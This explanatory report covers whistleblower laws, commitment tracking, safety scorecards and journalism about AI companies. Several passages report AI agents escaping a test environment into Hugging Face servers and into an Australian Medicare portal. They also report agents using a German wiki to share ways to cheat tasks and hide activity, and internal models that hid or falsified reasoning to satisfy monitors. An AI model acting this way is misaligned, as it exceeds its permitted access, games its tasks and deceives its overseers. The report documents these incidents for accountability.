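A whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing someone for reporting certain things to certain people. An insider needs to know whether the law covers them, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what remedies they have if the employer retaliates. The answers differ a good deal among California's SB 53, the EU's rules and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Congress has not yet passed.

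| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law involving AI, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
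| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The employer's own channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Varies by country, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

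Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, but many dangerous acts in AI development are legal. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this problem with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any federal law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned the government.

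SB 53 might not have helped much either. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it has no such threshold, but they don't mention that SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act itself. Since the act makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, an employee who saw the company skip a promised test could report it without having to predict a disaster. California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking by any employee, may cover colleagues whose jobs fall outside SB 53's narrow definition, but contractors are less protected.

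SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Developers must update the employee every month on the investigation and present the reports to officers and directors each quarter. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports to the state. The summary could provide the first official figure on how often insiders at AI companies raise concerns, although that figure will have the same ambiguity as a hotline's figures.

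The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Specific protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began only in August 2026, about nine months later. This protection also works through each member state's employment law. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but would probably struggle to use European law to get their job back.

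The American bill would be the strongest of the three in some respects. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. No contract, including an arbitration agreement, could waive these rights. The bill borrows its rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law, and SB 53's rules are similar. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

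Those rules matter because employers can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the decision. Without a rule requiring the employer to produce its evidence, such a case rests on the employee's word against the company's.

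Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. A letter from 22 groups urged Congress to pass it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the protections have a better chance of a vote there. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

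None of these laws lists journalists or outside safety evaluators among the people an employee may freely report to. EU rules protect public disclosure only in special circumstances, such as an imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to act. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but legislators left out the independent organisation.

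### Who advises insiders

Employees often can't tell whether a concern is serious, whether the law covers it or whether anyone else has noticed the same thing. Asking a colleague may be risky, and asking an outsider may breach a confidentiality agreement. Several nonprofits try to help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, takes insiders' questions to independent experts, worded so that they reveal no company secrets. Psst, which Amber Scorah co-founded, lets people store information in an encrypted digital safe, and its lawyers can check whether others have deposited something similar. People who wouldn't come forward alone may be willing to do so together. General whistleblower organisations, such as the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, also offer legal help.

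These groups probably know more about the climate in AI companies than any other outsiders, but their knowledge is skewed because contented staff don't call them. They also campaign for stronger laws. Koch, Scorah and Alex Turner wrote as people who help whistleblowers when they criticised OpenAI in an October 2026 article, and they did not try to be neutral.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

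The case involved three members of OpenAI's safety staff. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said more vaguely that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later spoke of a pattern of misconduct.

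On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, along with their own accounts of what the company had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out these accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), she said she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

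Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its newest model, Astra.

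OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details and did not connect the decision with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Koch and his co-authors pointed to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. At the end of the month, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. If OpenAI did dismiss people for helping evaluators, this looks very bad. But the timing can't prove that it did, and a company that welcomes evaluators still needs rules about what staff may send them.

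The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have sent something without permission. OpenAI could have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because the people involved had become inconvenient. The three people's cases may also differ, since Wang's account of the email doesn't involve an outside evaluator.

To determine whether the dismissals were justified, an outsider would need OpenAI's information-handling policy at the time, the messages themselves, Korbak's instructions for dealing with METR, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety. METR could confirm what it received, but might not be able to confirm whether Korbak had permission to send it. OpenAI holds most of the remaining evidence and has legitimate reasons to keep it private, including the privacy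 of its former staff and the risk of a lawsuit, but it could cite the same reasons if the dismissals were unjustified.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose some of this, but one would be difficult to bring under SB 53. Korbak's work on a safety incident probably made him a covered employee, but the act doesn't protect what he told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. He would have to show that OpenAI was really punishing him for a protected report, such as a warning to his managers about a catastrophic risk.

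Whoever is right, OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three did wrong, so employees who deal with evaluators may not know what is allowed, and their safest course is to say less. The letter described current staff as afraid to speak up. Its signatories had just lost their jobs and had reason to present OpenAI in a bad light, but they also knew the people they were describing. An anonymous staff survey taken before October and repeated afterwards could have tested their claim without anyone having to decide whether the dismissals were fair.

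## What can watchdogs and researchers learn from public documents?

A survey of AI company employees would need their trust and probably the company's help, but anyone can read what a company publishes. Some watchdogs track whether a company keeps its promises over time. Others, along with academic researchers, grade many companies against the same list of criteria.

### How commitment tracking works

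Tracking policy changes starts with saving dated copies of each policy, because a company can replace a web page without telling anyone. Software can do this automatically. Open Terms Archive, a public project that records the terms of online services, has been checking documents from generative AI providers twice a day since November 2025. It covers 56 documents from 12 services. Some developers also publish their own version histories. Google DeepMind, for example, lists four dated versions of its safety framework, from May 2024 to April 2026.

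The tracker then compares versions. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who read only the new version would not have known about the earlier, stricter rule.

Finally, the tracker decides whether the promise applied to a new model and, if it did, compares the promise with that model's system card. Asking the company is also important, because it may have done something without publishing it.

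The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, publishes its findings on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes four of its cases, which range from a near-certain breach to a policy change that was made openly and broke no rule.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Elon Musk's company xAI published a full safety framework on 20 August 2025. Under the framework, a system must have a "dishonesty rate" below 50% on a test called MASK before xAI deploys it (xAI, 2025). MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model.

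xAI argued in the model card that the result did not raise serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But its threshold made no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the card, xAI wrote that it ran the test because the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model.

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out the discrepancy, and The Information later reported it. This is the clearest of the four cases because both numbers come from xAI and anyone can compare them.

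It is harder to say whether the breach made anyone less safe. Numerical thresholds make breaches easy to prove, but a company can still choose a bad one. Stein-Perlman thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which case xAI's threshold was a poor one. Gallagher thinks loss of control is arguably a greater risk with coding agents, which take actions on computers, than with chatbots. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit, so xAI could satisfy its policy with a model that contradicted its own beliefs on nearly half the questions.

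### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers identifies it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two risk levels in its framework. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and diverted suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

The Midas Project's complaint was about different safeguards, which are meant to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

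OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

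Because OpenAI's framework is public, outsiders can judge for themselves whether its wording was ambiguous. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that it was not, according to Gallagher. It also counts against OpenAI that it clarified the rule in the safety report for the model in question, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own tests and experts to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, and even a perfectly clear framework would not have changed that. The Midas Project also alleged that the release broke SB 53, which OpenAI denies.

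A similar problem arose in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that if the incident did not reach the framework's higher level, "Critical", OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. In August the company announced it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

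### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's safety framework commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning, and called it "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

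The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company's corrected position was that it did not think the improvement triggered the framework's requirements, but it had done extra testing anyway and would share the results shortly.

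A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing is circumstantial evidence for this, but a reasoning mode can also improve a good deal without a new underlying model if it uses more computing power on each answer.

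The tracker doesn't need to settle that question, because the framework's wording refers to performance, and a jump from 31% to 85% is hard to call immaterial. A high score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but the evaluation would have been meant to find out whether it is. The documents support the fairly narrow criticism that Google released a much stronger system without publishing safety results for it at the time, but they can't show that Google skipped the tests.

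### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version, 3.0, removed the promise to pause. The company announced the change and gave its reasons, so there was no hidden breach. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors in expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

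Tracking commitments can show that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but not whether it was wrong to do so. That depends mainly on whether a pause by one company would have made anyone safer.

Watchtower also covers a less conspicuous change. Just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document meant to comply with the law. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, sets out a tiered system for evaluating models, and explains the company's approach to mitigation. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it attaches no binding mitigations to the tiers.

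Anthropic therefore has a detailed policy that it wrote voluntarily and a vaguer one written for the law. OpenAI has also published a separate compliance framework, whereas Google DeepMind has not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A company has a reason to keep the two documents separate, since it could break the law by failing to keep a specific promise in the legal one. It may also want to revise its voluntary policy quickly as the science changes. Someone who checks only the compliance document could find that the company had followed it fully and still learn little about whether it had kept the more demanding promises in its voluntary policy.

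### *The OpenAI Files*

Policies and system cards contain little about how executives treat their boards or staff. In June 2025 the Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, tried to fill this gap for OpenAI with a compilation, *The OpenAI Files*. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the compilation drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. It covered restrictive exit agreements, broken safety commitments, and possible conflicts of interest among the board members overseeing OpenAI's restructuring.

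Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material in the OpenAI Files had already appeared in the press. For example, the compilation quotes Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI and wrote when he left that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

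Collecting scattered reports can reveal a pattern that no single article would. One departing executive's complaint could stem from a personal quarrel, but similar complaints from people who left in different years are harder to dismiss. The number of sources can overstate the evidence, because several articles may rely on the same few insiders. The compilers also set out to document concerns, so their work doesn't show how many former employees thought the company was well run.

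### The AI Safety Index

Commitment tracking works on one promise at a time and is hard to use for comparing companies. People usually use scorecards for that. The best-known one for frontier developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey about topics companies often leave out of their publications, such as whistleblowing and external testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (Zhipu) replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about.

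Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The findings behind the grades are often more informative than the grades themselves. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. By June 2026, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy, but the other seven companies had not. The institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which shows why reading the policy is not enough.

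### Checking the index's arithmetic

The index uses the American grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0 and so on, with intermediate values for pluses and minuses. Anthropic's grades convert as follows.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
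| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The points add up to 15.3, which makes an average of 2.55. But the institute gives Anthropic's overall score as 2.66.

Rounding probably explains the gap. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The table shows the domain scores rounded to letters, so converting the letters back into points doesn't recover the exact scores. The institute also appears to round down, since it turned Anthropic's overall 2.66 into a C+ (2.3) even though a B- (2.7) was much closer. If it rounds domain scores the same way, a B- could stand for any average from 2.7 to just under 3.0. Anthropic's overall score could then be anywhere between 2.55 and about 2.9, a range that includes 2.66. The other eight companies' scores are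 also higher than the averages of their letters, as rounding down would produce.

Readers should therefore use the numerical scores and ignore small differences between them. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+. It received a C+ in the previous edition, and one passage of the full report gives it a C+ in this edition too. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If five reviewers graded a domain and one changed a company's grade by one step, that company's overall score would move by about 0.01, enough to close the gap.

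The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, is also confusing. The Future of Life Institute writes on its web page that "No company exceeds C-", which suggests that at least one company got a C-. But in the table that appears in both its two-page summary and its full report, the highest grade is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, so D+ is the figure to quote. Rounding might explain the difference. An average of 1.6, for example, would be a C- when rounded to the nearest grade and a D+ when rounded down, but the institute doesn't publish the domain averages that would confirm this.

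### Weights and judgment

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the ten indicators on information sharing carry the same weight as the four on existential safety. This helps companies that publish a lot. If the index left out information sharing, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would fall from 2.55 to 2.40, though the company would still come first.

Within a domain, reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit. One reviewer might grade governance mainly on a company's legal structure and another on its treatment of whistleblowers. This discretion lets experts respond to evidence that a fixed formula would handle badly. They can, for example, mark down a company that has excellent paperwork but a record of retaliation. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre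 or were split between high and low grades.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, a cause the institute campaigns for. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies like itself that release open-weight models, because their customers can build in their own safety controls. This is fair for some of the tests of model behaviour, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

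Comparisons over time need similar caution. The Summer 2026 edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's October dismissals, which could well have affected OpenAI's C for governance.

### Yes-or-no scoring

Researchers can rely less on judgment by asking narrower questions. Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments using yes-or-no indicators whose wording they took from the text. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index inspired their method. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

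The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague promises. For instance, one commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what would count. They gave the point if a company identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection received it.

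Scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which signed about a year after the first companies, to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. After the security of model weights, companies scored lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, with half scoring zero. This result is more damning than the low security scores, because a reward scheme only works if outsiders know it exists.

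The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but this is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Wang and colleagues published every individual score with its justification, so readers can catch mistakes. For example, the paper gives two different averages for model weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the text. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

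### When companies report on themselves

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is an example of research based only on companies' accounts of their own conduct. In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an accord with eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on democracy and voting, collected what the companies had said about their progress to a US senator, on the accord's website and in reply to its own questions.

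About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website or answered the Brennan Center. Many answers were too general to be useful. The social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, but named no specific measures. The researchers accepted companies' claims when rating them, and warned that it was "often impossible" for outsiders to verify the progress companies reported. The accord had no agreed measures of success and gave nobody the right to audit the signatories.

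A well-documented answer could therefore earn a good rating even if it was false. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem, and acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

### Disclosure and conduct

Scorecards tend to underrate companies that do good work without publishing it and overrate companies that publish good policies but ignore them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rules let a company keep a point for a documented good deed even when its other conduct contradicted it.

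The Future of Life Institute partly corrects for this by including news reports, lawsuits and accounts of retaliation. That makes its grades more realistic, but also dependent on which companies journalists investigate. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for which they had no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported incidents. A clean record may reflect good conduct, or only that few reporters are looking.

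Commitment tracking has the opposite bias, because only a company that has made a specific promise can break it. Anthropic drew criticism for weakening an unusually strong safety framework, while Mistral had none to violate. During the Deep Think dispute, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that do nothing get "a free pass". A scorecard that gives no credit for silence helps correct this, so monitors do better when they use both methods.

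### How much do rival ratings agree?

Experience in finance shows the risk of relying on a single scorecard. Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and investors use these ratings to choose shares. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six such agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so one agency could rate a company as responsible while another rated it as mediocre.

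The researchers traced 56% of the divergence to measurement, meaning that agencies assessed the same attribute differently. Another 38% came from agencies including different attributes (scope), and only 6% came from differences in weighting. The researchers also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence its scores on particular attributes.

AI scorecards differ widely on how good the leading companies are, but they appear to agree more on which companies lead. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first and Anthropic second, and the AI Safety Index reversed them. Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments, 34% when Stelling and colleagues compared its safety framework with risk management in other industries, and a C+ on the index. The scorecards measured different things at different times, so these results don't contradict each other.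 Quoting one score without saying what it measured could make Anthropic look excellent or negligent.

Agreement between scorecards is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute drew on indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, and on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. A mistake or blind spot in one of these sources could affect several ratings. The rater effect may also be a problem, since a reviewer who generally trusts Anthropic could interpret ambiguous evidence about it more favorably in every domain.

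The institute could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. It could also ask some reviewers to grade evidence with the company's name removed, although experts would probably still recognise most companies.

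## What can journalists uncover?

Scorecards and commitment trackers depend on journalists for much of the information that companies would rather not publish. A reporter can promise a source confidentiality, obtain internal documents and talk to people whom the company has harmed. A reporter can also put an allegation to the company and print the reply. A company can ignore a researcher's email with few consequences, but if it ignores a newspaper, the article will report the allegation and say that the company did not respond.

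Journalists have no right to see anything, though, and whistleblower laws do little to protect AI staff who talk to them. The October dismissals at OpenAI may also discourage staff from talking, although the company denies punishing anyone for being outspoken, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

### Checking an insider's claim

Reporters first establish who the source is and how they know what they claim. Someone who attended a meeting is a better source than someone who heard about it afterwards. The reporter then asks for anything written at the time, such as an email or a chat message, and checks its names, dates and format against other material in case it is a forgery. A second source helps only if their knowledge is independent, so two engineers who heard the same story from the same manager count as one source.

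Next, the reporter looks for evidence outside the company, such as court filings, server logs or a victim's records, and gives the company a chance to respond. An editor, and often a lawyer, checks that the wording doesn't go beyond the evidence. The Associated Press's published rules allow anonymous sources only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the material is vital to the story and unavailable any other way.

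Readers see little of the reporting behind a story. "Emails viewed by" a newspaper means that a reporter has read the emails. "People familiar with the matter" could be employees, former employees, investors or lawyers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox how OpenAI enforced the non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Departing employees who refused risked losing the company equity they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo had spoken publicly about his refusal, so Piper had a named person's account as well as the documents.

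Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then obtained more papers, including some from the entity that held employees' equity. The entity's papers, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI sweeping powers to cancel the equity or stop people selling it. His signature made his denial harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read the clause.

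Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. The speed of this retreat strongly suggests that the reporting caused it. The concession was also easy to make, since OpenAI says it had never carried out the threat to cancel equity. In July, according to the Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

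### AI agents on a German wiki

When a developer's agents interfere with someone else's computers, some of the evidence is, unusually, outside the company.

In late August 2026, researchers looking for unauthorised agent activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents had been using it as a message board since May, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. The researchers gave their findings to Reuters, which published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) on 4 September.

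The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Both are weak evidence, because anyone can choose a username and Microsoft has many customers. OpenAI employees' repeated visits to the site afterwards are stronger evidence. But only insiders could say what OpenAI knew, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that its officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

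Four people also said that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and public logs can't settle that dispute. The company complained that it had not been allowed to read the researchers' report before publication. Reporters sometimes hold back a full report so that a company can't publish its own version first, but this limits how well the company can respond.

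After the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The timing matters because, by Nolan's account, EU rules give developers 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe. The press obtained an acknowledgement that Congress had been unable to get. Two members had already asked OpenAI about other cases like the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

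### The Australian Medicare site

Commentators often mention the wiki alongside an intrusion into an Australian government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, not a reporter, revealed that intrusion on 23 September 2026. An OpenAI agent had entered a public portal for Medicare statistics in June and gained access to non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

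*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had not informed Australia for three months because it did not know about the intrusion until a review in August. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November, at a senator's request, made it possible to check this explanation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used them to compile a timeline. The agent broke in on 19 June, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The company's explanation therefore does not account for the last four weeks of the delay, after its security team had documented the incident.

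The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff did not notice the message until the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Australia's ABC News later obtained the email. Journalists got OpenAI's explanation on the record, but only a parliament, using its power to demand documents, showed what the explanation had left out.

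### Emails about monitoring

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's reprint of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

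The newspaper had seen the emails, so there is good evidence for the warning, but only the employees' word supports their claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. "Ignored" is slightly misleading, since the executives answered and gave a reason. That reason is the most valuable part for anyone studying the company's incentives, because outsiders rarely see written evidence of executives putting a release date ahead of a safety concern. The emails can't show whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

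*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson. He said that the company took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its research, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. In the quoted remarks, he did not dispute the emails. The summary also mentions that OpenAI had paused the release of GPT-6.1. The intrusions had already put the company under pressure to slow down by then, so the pause can't be credited to this story.

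### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy human monitors. People disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed. Several employees of frontier developers felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

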